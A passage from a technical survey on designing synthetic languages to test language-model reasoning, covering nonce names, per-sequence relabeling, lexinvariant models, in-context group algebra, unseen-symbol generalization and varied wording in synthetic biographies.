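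None of these planning experiments compares different kinds of new name on the same tasks. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) made that comparison in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, using the rules of 35 games written in a logical language. Four models had to work out, among other things, the state of a game after a given move. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the original names, getting the whole state right 96% of the time. The researchers then replaced the names with numbered placeholders ("term1", "term2"), unrelated dictionary words such as "chair" and "forest", or random strings of 5 to 8 letters and digits. Placeholders and random strings only remove the familiar meanings, whereas dictionary words add other meanings that might interfere with the rules, which is a reason to avoid real words when testing only whether a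 model can apply a rule.

### Disguised languages and invented worlds

Contestants in linguistics olympiads get a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, then work out the grammar and translate new sentences. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) points out that these puzzles are self-contained, since the examples are enough to infer all the rules. But the languages are real, so a model may have read about them.

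*The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) measured how much models already know about the languages in the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. Nine large models answered multiple-choice factual questions about each language and tried to identify languages from single words. All nine scored clearly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. So a few words in their normal spelling can be enough for a model to use outside knowledge.

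LingOly-TOO, a benchmark by Khouja and colleagues, addresses this by disguising the spelling of the puzzle languages. The solver still has to work out the same grammar but can no longer recognize the language from its words. As with T5's loss on COGS, a model may score lower on the disguised puzzles because it has lost knowledge it had been using in place of reasoning, or because it handles strange strings less well. Separating the two explanations requires an easier task with the same strings, such as finding a word in the examples and copying its translation.

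SynthWorlds, Gu and colleagues' collection with one version using real names and another using invented names, includes something close to this control. Six models answered questions that required combining two to four facts, such as who gave their name to the city where a certain actor was born. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer. When the models had to answer from memory, they scored about 20 with real names and about 0 with invented ones. When they received ten documents that included all the necessary facts, the difference disappeared, and some models did slightly better with invented names, so unfamiliar names didn't stop these models from combining facts they were given.

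The difference came back when the models had to find the documents. With a single search, the advantage of real names was larger than when the models answered from memory, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models could alternate between searching and reasoning, the advantage was smaller than from memory, by 5.2 and 10.3 points respectively. The search system, which also relied on a language model, found fewer of the right documents when the names were invented. Someone who looked only at the final answers might have mistaken this search failure for poor reasoning by the model that wrote them.

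In another task, the models had to get from one page to another by following links. When they could see only the links, real names raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and the two Kimi K2 models, and by about 20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. The written reasoning suggests that the models used what they already knew about the names. With real names, GPT-5-mini mentioned people or places that it hadn't yet come across on any page in 48% of its steps, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 60%. One model reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and so would probably link to pages about Brussels. Letting the models read the pages as well narrowed the gap by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini.

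Gu and colleagues argue that a test that uses only invented names would be hard to interpret. A model that fails might be unable to do the reasoning, or it might only lack background knowledge it normally uses. With a matching version that uses familiar names, the researcher can see whether the model also fails when that knowledge is available.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* instead keeps familiar words but makes their usual patterns unhelpful. The prompts describe invented languages whose rules go against common patterns in ordinary text, and they contain no examples of correct output. A model that only continued the text in the most usual way would therefore tend to get it wrong. One group of tasks compares prompts that only mention a feature with prompts that tell the model to use it, because a mention alone might make the feature more frequent in the output. Another asks for translations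 into an invented language, and the researchers compared those translations with an answer key.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and Qwen with and without step-by-step reasoning. They collected 50 outputs per model for each rule, using three wordings of most prompts. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the key exactly. This is good evidence that the models can act on the meaning of a new rule, which is all the researchers set out to show. The results give little indication of how reliably the models do so, and most of the models are well behind current ones.

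### Which names suit which question

Nonce words are the natural choice for testing whether a model can use a word it has just encountered. People encounter new names in the same way, and experiments on children use invented words such as "gorp" and "pilk" that follow the sound patterns of English. The generator should make new nonce words for each study, because those in published papers are on the internet and may be in the next model's pretraining text. If a model's pretraining text is searchable, it is worth checking that the words don't occur in it.

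New tokens instead test whether a model's grasp of a rule is independent of how it represents the symbols. They also suit anyone who plans to add tokens to a model in practice. The test needs more than one set of starting values for the tokens, because T5 scored 32% with one set and 6% with another. An untrained network of the same design should get the same test, to show whether the language itself is too hard or pretraining is the obstacle.

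To measure how much a model relies on what it already knows, a researcher needs matching texts, some with real names and others with invented ones, as in SynthWorlds. Real words in the wrong roles are useful mainly for testing whether a model can set their meanings aside. They are a poor way to test whether it can apply a rule, because the words' usual meanings may cause it to fail even if it can.

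For the three-place language, a sensible design would use a few hundred nonce names that the tokenizer splits into the same number of pieces, each equally likely to be the start, the end or the place between. Some questions should ask only about a road that one of the statements mentions directly, such as whether a road leads from Tavmor to Ondrel. A model that gets these wrong is having trouble with the names or the wording, so its errors on longer routes can't be attributed to the hidden rule. If a model answers them correctly but still fails when the route goes through a third place, the names are probably not the cause.

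## Giving names a new meaning in every sequence

An invented name such as Tavmor means nothing to a model before training, but it gains a meaning during training if it always stands for the same thing. Researchers can prevent this by reassigning names to things in every sequence (each separate text the model reads). Tavmor might then be the starting point in one text, the destination in the next and missing from a third.

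*Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) used this idea to turn news articles into a reading test. A program replaced every mention of a person, place or other named thing with a marker, and randomly reassigned the markers each time it loaded an article. A model had to find the answer in the article, because what it had read about the same people elsewhere didn't help.

### Why the names carry no information

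Suppose the generator has N names and hands them out at random, without regard to the answer. Each name is then equally likely to be the starting point whether the answer is yes or no:

P(Tavmor is the start | yes) = P(Tavmor is the start | no) = 1/N

By Bayes' rule, learning that Tavmor is the start leaves the probability of "yes" where it was. The same holds for whole texts. Let π be a relabeling, which swaps names one for one throughout a text x. The generator is as likely to write π(x) as x, and both have the same answer, so

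P(answer | π(x)) = P(answer | x)

(If the answer is itself a name, π changes it too.) The best possible prediction therefore depends only on the pattern of where names recur, which all relabelings of a text share. Numbering the names in order of first appearance makes this pattern visible. The two example texts about Tavmor, Pelisk and Ondrel become "1 to 2, 3 to 1; from 3 to 2?" and "1 to 2, 3 to 2; from 3 to 1?". The answer is yes for the first and no for the second, and a model can tell them apart only by which numbers recur where.

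The argument requires names to be drawn at random, and a systematic naming scheme can sharply reduce accuracy. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) trained small transformers to find truth values that make a logical formula true. With ordinary training data, 95.62% of the solutions were correct. Işık and Li then renamed the symbols so that the symbols always first appeared in the solution in the same order. This left the logic unchanged, but accuracy fell to 41.57%. Adding random renaming during training brought it back to 93.85%.

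Renaming also works less well on natural text than in a language written from scratch, where the generator places the names and software doesn't have to find them. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes pretraining on text in which names are replaced by placeholders that keep their meaning only within one document. The software missed 10–13% of the mentions. Descriptions such as "the 44th President" can also identify someone without a name, and pronouns still reveal gender.

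### Lexinvariant language models

One can extend the renaming from a few names to every token. Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, call a model lexinvariant if it gives a text the same probability under every relabeling of the vocabulary:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)) for every π

If the tokens are letters, such a model must assign the same probability to "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke", because the second is the first with each letter consistently replaced by another. At the start of a text, the model has no information about which letter each symbol stands for.

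To build one, Huang and colleagues removed the learned embeddings from a transformer. For each sequence, they drew a new random list of numbers for every token from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and the token kept that list throughout the sequence. The model uses the same lists to produce its predictions, so it cannot learn anything specific to a particular token.

Huang and colleagues proved that such a model can, in principle, still predict English well. They defined a lexinvariant version of any language model by averaging the model's probabilities over all relabelings. As a text gets longer, the average gap between the two models' predictions shrinks toward zero, whatever the language. To bring the gap below ε with high probability, the text needs about d/ε⁴ tokens, where d is the vocabulary size (ignoring logarithmic factors). Halving the gap thus takes up to 16 times as much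 text.

A toy language shows why this happens. Suppose it has only two texts, "ababab" and "babbbb", and a reader doesn't know which letter is which. After "aba", the text could be the first one, or the second with its letters swapped, so the next letter could be "b" or "a". If it is "b", only the first text fits and the reader can predict the rest. Each new token either reveals something about which letter is which or was equally predictable under every assignment still possible.

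The trained models behaved much as the theorem suggests. They had 150 million parameters, read sequences of 512 tokens and learned from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Huang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. With single characters as tokens, the gap between the lexinvariant model and an ordinary model was about nine times the ordinary model's average perplexity at the start of a text. After 511 tokens, the lexinvariant model reached a perplexity of 3.38, compared with 2.00 for the ordinary model.

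The model must therefore have worked out which character was which. To check, Huang and colleagues gave it English enciphered by a fixed swap of letters. Without changing its parameters, they trained a small second network to read the true letters from its internal state. By the last 100 characters of a sequence, the recovered key was 99.6% correct on average. In a text about a man named Joe and his "zat", the model first narrowed "z" to b, h, c or m, then settled on b near the end, after the phrase "flew zackward".

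This result suggests that relabeling may not be enough to hide natural text. A token's identity reveals nothing at first, but English has such distinctive patterns that a model trained for the purpose can recover the original text. Ordinary pretrained models seem much worse at this. *Rashid* (2026) uses letter ciphers to present existing languages to models as new ones, and the models it tested couldn't undo the cipher even with step-by-step instructions. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) instead substitutes whole tokens, swapping a chosen share of the vocabulary in a prompt's examples. Both ciphers work only because of the models' limits, which change from year to year.

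#### What the model gains and what it costs

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the models could manipulate arbitrary symbols. In one task, the model reads a table such as "A->2 C->4 G->5" and has to complete "C->". In the other, it sees a few examples of a reordering and has to apply the same reordering to new symbols. They report that lexinvariant models were four times as accurate as ordinary ones on average, with ratios from 1.6 to almost 19 depending on the training text and vocabulary. Averaged over all twelve comparisons, accuracy was 23% for ordinary models and 70% for lexinvariant ones, a ratio of about three.

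Much of the gain depends on how the test picks its symbols. In those comparisons, every token in the vocabulary was equally likely to appear, including very rare ones. When Huang and colleagues instead picked tokens in proportion to their frequency in text, the ordinary models averaged 50% and the lexinvariant ones 69%. In one comparison, the ordinary model won by 76% to 63%. Huang and colleagues think that ordinary models can do well in this second test by guessing common letters. Their embeddings for rare tokens may also be poor, which would hurt them in the first test. In either case, the fourfold figure doesn't measure reasoning alone.

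The drawback is that the model needs a longer context, because it has to use the beginning of every text to work out what the symbols mean. A character vocabulary has 128 tokens and T5's has about 32,000. The theorem implies that the larger vocabulary may need about 250 times as much text. With that vocabulary, the perplexity gap still shrank within 512 tokens, but far more slowly, because most of the vocabulary never appears in so short a text and few tokens appear twice. Program code was easier than Wikipedia because its structure is more regular. Huang and colleagues consider full lexinvariance too strong for practical use, because a prompt would have to define every word and supply every fact. They also tried a mild version that scrambles 20% of the tokens. On BIG-bench, a broad collection of tests, this version was 25% more likely to improve a score than to lower it.

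These drawbacks are small in a synthetic language because the researcher can limit the vocabulary to a few dozen tokens and repeat each one many times within a sequence.

### Algebra with letters that have no fixed meaning

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, built such a language and then looked inside the model to see how it solved the problems. The hidden rules come from finite groups. A group is a set of elements with a way of combining any two to get an element of the set. The simplest kind works like a clock. With the hours 0, 1 and 2, combining means adding and wrapping around, so 1 and 1 make 2, and 1 and 2 make 0. Every group has an identity, an element that changes nothing when combined with another (here 0), and every element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. Combining must also be associative, meaning that (x·y)·z always equals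 x·(y·z).

The training data used clocks with 3 to 10 hours and the symmetries of the triangle, square and pentagon. A symmetry is a rotation or flip that leaves the shape looking the same. Adding hours on a clock gives the same result in any order, but rotating a square and then flipping it can give a different result from flipping it first.

For each sequence, the generator picks one or more groups with at most 16 elements in total and assigns each element a letter from a pool of 16. If m, t and r stand for 0, 1 and 2 on the three-hour clock, the sequence will contain facts like "tt=r", "tr=m" and "mt=t". In the next sequence, t might stand for 0 or for a quarter turn of a square. Each sequence has 200 facts, or about 1,000 tokens. The model is a transformer with four layers, trained from scratch to predict the next token.

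The model learned the task almost perfectly. Its accuracy rose with the number of facts it had read, and it needed more facts for larger groups. It did nearly as well on groups it had not seen in training. The training data contained two of the five different groups with eight elements (the eight-hour clock and the symmetries of the square), and the model was close to perfect on the other three.

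#### A shortcut that renaming left in place

High accuracy on these sequences is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can answer a repeated question by finding the earlier copy. A group with eight elements has 8 × 8 = 64 facts. Two such groups use all 16 letters and have 128 facts between them, so a sequence of 200 facts must repeat some of them. By the end of a sequence, about 90% of the questions had already appeared with their answers, compared with 45% after 50 facts.

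Renaming can't remove this shortcut. It makes a letter's identity useless but preserves every repetition, and a model needs only repetition to copy. The three-place language has the same weakness. For example, a text might contain the statement that a road leads from Tavmor to Pelisk, followed by the question of whether a traveler can get from Tavmor to Pelisk. The model only has to find the two names together in the right order, even if every text uses new names.

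To rule out copying, Todd and colleagues tested the model on sequences whose final question, say "tr=", had not appeared earlier, either as "tr" or in reverse as "rt". The model was still nearly perfect, so it had learned something beyond copying. It learned this later than copying, since its accuracy on these questions stayed low early in training and then rose abruptly.

Held-out questions show that the model uses a method other than copying, but not which one, because most sequences allow several. The researchers therefore wrote five sets of sequences, each containing the facts that one method needs. In every set except the one for copying, they removed the copies that would have let the model answer without that method. The table shows the model's accuracy on 400 sequences of each kind.

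| Method | Example | After 50 facts | After 100 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | "tr=m" appeared earlier, so "tr=" is m | 100% | 100% |
| Commutative copying | "rt=m" appeared earlier, so "tr=" is m | 98% | 99% |
| Identity recognition | "mt=t" shows that m is the identity, so "mr=" is r | 99% | 100% |
| Cancellation | "tm=t" and "tt=r" have used up t and r, so "tr=" must be m | 97% | 92% |
| Associativity | "ab=y", "xa=c" and "cb=z" together give "xy=z" | 60.2% | 56.5% |

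Cancellation works because combining t with different elements always gives different results. The last row shows that the model had only partly learned associativity, one of the properties that define a group. Even 60% may overstate what it had learned, since the model could have eliminated some wrong answers by other means. This weakness was not apparent in the overall score because the model seldom needs associativity. Todd and colleagues wrote a program for each method and applied them in turn to random training sequences. Averaged over sequence lengths, copying solved 67.9% of the questions and commutative copying another 12.1%. Associativity, which was applied last, added only 3.6%.

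Identity recognition solved 28.7% of held-out questions, cancellation another 39.1% and associativity another 16.9%. The model got 87.3% right, but the first two methods account for only 67.8%. It must have answered about a fifth of the questions correctly in some other way, perhaps by using associativity, which it had partly learned, or by guessing among the few letters that remained.

#### Checking the methods inside the model

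A score on a targeted data set shows what a model can do when the right facts are present, but not how it does it, so Todd and colleagues intervened in the model's computations. A transformer's attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one. The researchers took a head's output from a sequence where copying was possible and inserted it into one where copying was not possible. For one head, this raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08.

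The same head did the commutative copying, which was a shortcut in the strict sense. If "rt" is m, then "tr" is also m on a clock, but not always for the symmetries of a square. The head favored the letter it had found more than 97% of the time, even when that letter was wrong. Copying usually gave the right answer in training because eight of the eleven training groups were clocks.

In identity recognition, one head raised the scores of both letters in the question, and the copying head lowered the score of the letter that earlier facts had shown to be the identity, leaving the other letter with the higher score. When the researchers inserted a false fact that made an ordinary letter look like the identity, the copying head suppressed that letter instead. For cancellation, they found that one part of the internal state favored all the letters of the group and another ruled out those already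 used. Swapping the first part between two sequences changed the answer as predicted in 99.8% of cases.

The order in which the model learned the methods fits how often each one is useful. After the punctuation, it learned which letters belong together, then copying, then commutative copying. Identity recognition and cancellation then improved together, and the model learned associativity last.

Todd and colleagues also tried tables that aren't groups. The model did worst on magmas, where combining two elements can give any result. The other facts in an arbitrary table don't determine a missing entry, so this isn't a failure of reasoning. The model did well on semigroups, which are associative but need not have an identity or allow cancellation. This is hard to reconcile with its weakness on associativity, and suggests that the list of methods is incomplete.

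### When transformers can handle unseen symbols

The algebra model always worked with the same 16 letters. A separate question is whether a model can apply a rule to symbols it has never seen in training. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) studies this mathematically, using template tasks. A template is a pattern of placeholders, such as αα, with the answer "same", or αβ, with the answer "different". The generator fills the placeholders with symbols. After training on AA, BB, AB and BA, a model should label CC "same" and CD "different".

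They proved that fully connected networks, an older and simpler design, can't learn this however much data they get. In a simplified version of the argument, such a network labels a new text by its similarity to the training texts, measured only by how many positions match. CC doesn't match AA or AB in any position, so it is equally unlike both. A transformer's attention also compares the tokens within a text, so CC can resemble AA because both repeat a token.

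For transformers, they proved that the error on unseen symbols is at most about

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

with probability close to 1 − δ. Here n is the number of training texts, C is a constant that depends on the task, and ρ measures the diversity of the symbols. If each text uses two symbols drawn evenly from a pool of m, then ρ = m/2. The guarantee needs both numbers to be large, so adding texts doesn't make up for a small pool of names. The proof covers a very wide transformer with one layer, in which training adjusts only the final step, so it is a guide to practice and no more. In experiments, ordinary transformers needed a surprising amount of data even for simple templates. One extra parameter in each attention head, which makes it easier to detect repeated tokens, cut the amount about tenfold.

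Guan and Bradic (2026) refined the account of diversity in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*. Accidental overlaps mislead a model, because two training texts that happen to share a name look alike for a reason unrelated to the rule. A larger pool of names makes overlaps rarer. If texts in the three-place language use three names each, about half of all pairs share a name when the pool has 16 names, and 4.5% do when it has 200. Guan and Bradic showed that the arrangement of the overlaps also matters. Two naming schemes can use every name equally often and produce equally many overlaps, yet differ in how well the model extends the rule to new symbols, because in one scheme the overlaps are concentrated in a few texts or link particular kinds of text. A researcher should therefore check which texts share names as well as how often each name occurs.

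#### Producing a symbol the model has never seen

The task is harder when the answer is itself a new symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a simple transformer with large embeddings makes no progress early in training on copying an unseen token, even if copying is the whole task. Adding a parameter to each attention head that lets it pass a token's embedding straight through solves this for a single token.

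That remedy turned out to be incomplete. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) trained ten-layer transformers on logic puzzles such as "If A then B. A. B?", with the reasoning written out. The symbols came from pools of 150 to 9,600 tokens, and the vocabulary contained 100 more that never appeared in training. Ordinary transformers failed if a test puzzle contained even one of the unused tokens, because they had learned never to write it. Transformers with special copying heads could handle one new symbol when trained with the largest pool, but they failed at every pool size when all the symbols were new.

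The reason is that unused tokens become almost identical during training. Most training methods include weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. Tokens that appear in the data get pushed apart again, and the others don't. Lazić and colleagues proved, for a basic training method, that each step multiplies the distance between the output vectors of two unused tokens by at most

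1 − λη + ηr²p

where λ is the strength of the decay, η the step size, r a limit on the size of the model's final internal state, and p the highest probability the model gives to either token. As the model learns that these tokens never occur, p approaches zero, the factor drops below 1 and the two vectors move together. A puzzle with five new symbols then looks to the model much like a puzzle with one symbol repeated five times.

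Keeping the embeddings fixed at their random starting values prevented the collapse, and all the models generalized to new symbols. Resetting the embeddings every 100 steps also worked with a large enough pool or the copying heads. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) had already found that resetting helps. In its experiments, models could handle unseen tokens early in training but later lost the ability, so a test at the end of training would have missed it.

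The collapse also occurs in natural-language models. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the smallest model, the average similarity between these tokens' embeddings is 0.78, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest, it is 0.24 compared with 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on logic puzzles, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the reserved tokens as symbols, and under 500 with adjectives or letters. This similarity may help explain why T5 scored very low on COGS when its new tokens started from unused slots or from the average of all embeddings. In both cases, the new tokens may have started out nearly alike.

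#### Building the invariance into the model

Random renaming only encourages a model to treat names alike, so other researchers have changed the architecture to ensure it. In *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2024) gave every interchangeable symbol an embedding with a shared part, which marks it as a symbol, and a random part, which tells it apart from the others. Işık and Li went further with a model that processes the text once for each symbol, marking that symbol and masking the rest, then combines the results. Renaming the symbols only changes the order of these passes, so the solution is guaranteed to stay the same apart from the names. With the training data that had a fixed order of symbols, this model got 98.03%, while the ordinary transformer got 41.57%. The computation grows with the number of symbols,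 and the researchers tested at most ten.

Işık and Li measured how far other models fall short of this by renaming the symbols in a formula in every possible way, undoing the renaming in each solution, and counting how many different solutions remained. A score of 100% means that the solution never changed. Transformers trained with random renaming scored 93% on formulas with five symbols. GPT-5.2 scored 1%, although 99.7% of its solutions to such logic problems were correct. Most formulas have many solutions, and GPT-5.2 evidently gave a different one almost every time. A model can thus be sensitive to names without relying on them as a shortcut. A test for shortcuts should count wrong answers or use problems with only one right answer.

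## Writing each fact in several ways

Using new names in every text keeps a model from relying on particular names, but the wording around them stays the same. Suppose the three-place language writes every link as "A road leads from Tavmor to Ondrel". The starting point is always the fifth word and the destination the seventh, so a model can learn these positions without learning what "from" and "to" mean. Testing it on more texts with the same wording can't expose this shortcut, but a sentence such as "Ondrel lies at the end of a road from Tavmor" can, because a model that relies on position will reverse the link or miss it.

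Wording matters even more when a model has to recall facts from training than when the facts are in the prompt. In experiments with invented biographies, models trained on only one form of each fact could reproduce it but usually couldn't use it to answer a question.

### Ways to vary a text

The simplest method is to write several templates, which are sentences with gaps for the names. The templates should differ in structure as well as vocabulary. "A track runs from Tavmor to Ondrel" uses new vocabulary, but the names are still the fifth and seventh words.

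A small grammar gives more variety than a list of templates because it builds each sentence from parts. Four nouns ("road", "track", "path", "lane"), three verbs ("leads", "runs", "goes") and two orders ("from Tavmor to Ondrel", "to Ondrel from Tavmor") make 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 sentences. The generator can then choose a wording each time a fact comes up. One study of misalignment uses a separate grammar for every idea in its language.

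When a text contains several facts, their order can also become a cue. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a dataset of 400 invented people with four facts each. To remove this cue, the dataset includes all 4! = 24 orderings of each person's four sentences, for a total of 9,600 biographies.

Pronouns separate a fact from the name it belongs to. To link "She worked in Menlo Park" to a person, a model has to use an earlier sentence that names her. Repeating the full name puts it in the same sentence as the fact.

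An alias is another name for the same thing, such as "MIT" for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Bridging Modalities and Transferring Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment with models that match names in a text to entries in Wikidata. Adding aliases to the training data made the models better at matching aliases but moderately worse on some other names. In a language with invented names, the text has to introduce each alias ("Tavmor, also called Vesk"), since the model has no other source for it. The generator must also give aliases to starting points and destinations equally often, or having an alias becomes a cue.

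A language model can do the rewriting too, but its paraphrases may keep much of the original's structure. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) used 49 generated paraphrases of each of 36 documents. The prompt for academic papers specified the same section headers, equations and technical terms. The paper also used generated blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages with the same content, whose structure can vary more.

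### The synthetic biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, asked whether a model that has memorized a text can answer questions about it. This is hard to test with a model trained on the internet because it may have already seen the same questions, so they invented 100,000 people and trained models from scratch.

Each person has a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the city where they work. The program draws the first five independently, with 200 cities and 100 majors to choose from, and the employer determines the work city. A biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and the program picks each sentence from about 50 templates. One birth date sentence begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", and another template replaces "was born on" with "came into this world on".

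A model with 124 million parameters first trains on the biographies of all 100,000 people, then on questions and answers about half of them, such as "What major did Anya Briar Forger study?" The test uses the same six questions about the other half. The model has trained on these people's biographies but not on any questions about them, and only an exact answer counts as correct.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the held-out questions |
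|---|---|
| One, with the attributes in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, in the same order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, each shuffled | 70% |
| Five with different wording, each shuffled | 96.6% |

All these models trained for the same number of steps, so each person came up about 540 times whether the training data had one biography per person or five. The gain therefore came from variety, not from more training. The models with one biography per person had memorized the biographies, predicting the first token of each attribute in them with over 99% accuracy. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, still failed on the questions.

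In the first row of the table, each person had only one biography, so each fact always appeared in the same sentence. This was true even though the whole collection used about 50 templates for each attribute. A generator that picks a random template for each fact and then reuses that sentence throughout training has the same problem.

Shuffling helped more than rewording, but only when each person had biographies in several orders. A single shuffled biography per person gave worse results than the fixed order, probably because the fixed order always put the birth date right after the name. Accuracy with the fixed order was 33% on birth dates, which accounts for more than half of the 9.7% average.

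#### Where the model stores a fact

To explain these results, Allen-Zhu and Li looked at when a fact becomes available inside the model as it reads. They froze the trained model and gave it biographies. At six points, each just before one of the attributes, they trained a simple classifier to predict all six attributes from the model's internal state. (They also allowed a small adjustment to the embeddings.)

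When each person had one fixed biography, the classifier predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy reached almost 100%. The model needed the preceding text to retrieve the fact. In effect, it had learned that someone with this birthday who went to this university works at Meta, rather than that Anya works at Meta. A question gives only her name, which isn't enough to retrieve the employer.

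Training allows this because birth date and birth city together identify almost everyone. There are 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, which gives about 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people, and over 99% of the people have a combination that nobody else shares. Once a model has read those two attributes, it can predict the rest of the biography without using the name, and the training penalty is just as low as if it had used it.

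With five reworded and shuffled biographies, the classifier predicted all six attributes almost perfectly at the first point, when the model had read little more than the name and none of the attributes. The model must therefore have stored the facts with the name. Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this by giving the model only a full name. Across the training sets, a classifier's accuracy in this test closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions.

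With the order fixed and two differently worded biographies per person, the classifier at the first point identified the first token of the employer's name 3.0% of the time when later sentences used pronouns and 99.6% of the time when they repeated the full name.

Any order left fixed can act as a cue. In one version, Allen-Zhu and Li shuffled the biographies but always put the birth date before the birth city, the university before the major and the employer before the work city. The classifier then predicted the second attribute of a pair much better after the model had read the first. Writing five biographies per person reduced this dependence but didn't remove it.

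#### Two ways around the problem

Not every fact needs to be written in several ways. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five reworded and shuffled biographies each, and trained the model to answer questions about only these people. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The model had apparently learned from the varied biographies to store each person's facts with their name, and did the same for everyone else. Adding Wikipedia and books instead didn't help, so the extra text has to resemble the text whose facts the model needs to recall.

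The other way is to include questions from the start. When a model was trained on one biography of each person, together with questions about half the people, it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. Questions made up 80% of that training text, far more than in ordinary pretraining. So a model can learn to use a fact it has seen in only one wording, unless the questions are introduced only after it has memorized the text.

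These results matter for any synthetic language used to test whether a model can apply a hidden rule to memorized facts. A model that fails may be unable to apply the rule, or it may have stored the facts in a form that the test question doesn't retrieve. Telling these apart requires asking the model directly about individual facts.

### Later work on how much variety a model needs

*Physics of Language Models* (2025), a later paper in the same series, uses these biographies to compare model designs and picks new sentences to describe a person each time that person appears.

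In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) changed the biographies to track learning step by step without asking the model questions. Every sentence gives the full name and the type of fact before the fact itself, as in "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics". The penalty on the last word measures how well the model has learned that fact. A model that has learned only that there are 100 equally common majors gives each a probability of 0.01, for a penalty of −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6. A lower average penalty means the model has learned something about individuals.

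Each attribute had 25 templates. For each person, the program used 20 in training and kept 5 for testing, and the split varied from person to person. Every template therefore appeared in training, but the test paired it with people it had not appeared with before, so the model couldn't get a low penalty by remembering the sentence.

The models learned in three phases. First, they quickly picked up the overall frequencies, such as which majors exist. The penalty then stayed level for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Finally, the models began to learn about individuals. During the level period, they were learning to look back from the fact to the name. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by training a new model with the attention patterns of one that had already passed this period. The new model skipped it. They also found that shuffling the sentences was crucial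 and that some variety in the templates was necessary, in line with the earlier results.

Testing too early in training can make a good design look like a failure. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) found the same with a much simpler language. The language has 100 facts, each a pair of tokens, and 10 templates. Each template is a random process that produces filler tokens and leaves two gaps for a fact. A grid determines which facts appear in which templates during training, and the test uses the remaining combinations. Each fact appears about equally often however many templates it has, so only the variety of templates changes.

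Small transformers eventually got every training combination right at every level of variety. But they failed badly on the withheld combinations when each fact had appeared in only one or two templates and the gaps varied in position between templates. When the gaps were always in the same place, low variety slowed learning only a little, because the model could find the fact by its position. A researcher who never moved the facts would therefore have missed the problem. A medium level of variety worked best after about 3,000 steps, but by 16,000 steps the models with the most variety had caught up.

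#### Varying which name comes first

In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a generator that invents groups of three people, gives them jobs and links them by relations such as father and son or friend. It writes each fact in one of four sentence formats and shuffles the sentences. They varied the number of different paragraphs about each of 10,000 groups. Then they gave the model a sentence with two new names, such as "A is the father of B", and had it complete "B is the son of". Accuracy was 13.5% with one paragraph per group, 30% with three, 67% with five and 95% with ten.

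Variety couldn't make up for too few groups. With 2,000 groups, accuracy stayed at zero even with 100 paragraphs about each. The test also has a shortcut, because the right answer is always the first name in the prompt. A model could get every question right by copying that name, without knowing that "son" is the reverse of "father". Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that simple matching may solve some of these questions. Variety helped the models answer questions about new names, but they may have done so by copying.

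The main question was why models trained on "A is the father of B" often can't answer "Who is the father of B?", a failure known as the reversal curse. All four formats for relations put A before B. The models did far better when given A and asked for B than when given B and asked for A. The gap was about as large for "friend", where both directions use the same word, so it can't come from not knowing which words are inverses. A diffusion model, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides, showed almost no gap. Both results suggest that the order of the names in training causes the gap.

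Zhu and colleagues also conclude that writing facts in both orders nearly removes the gap, but their evidence doesn't test reversal. They found almost the same accuracy on "forward" and "reverse" questions about jobs, which the training text writes in both orders. Both kinds of question, however, name the person and ask for the job ("What is the job of…" and "…'s job is what?"). Including templates that begin with each of the two names is still sensible, because four formats with the same order leave the order as a cue.

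#### The cost of another format

More formats can also use up a small model's capacity. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained models with 35 million parameters on facts about 15,000 invented people, with ten phrasings of each fact. They chose the number of people so that the model would have trouble memorizing everything. A model trained only on biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts when completing biographical sentences. A model also trained on questions and answers about the same facts recalled 18.8% on that task, though it answered nearly 100% of the questions correctly.

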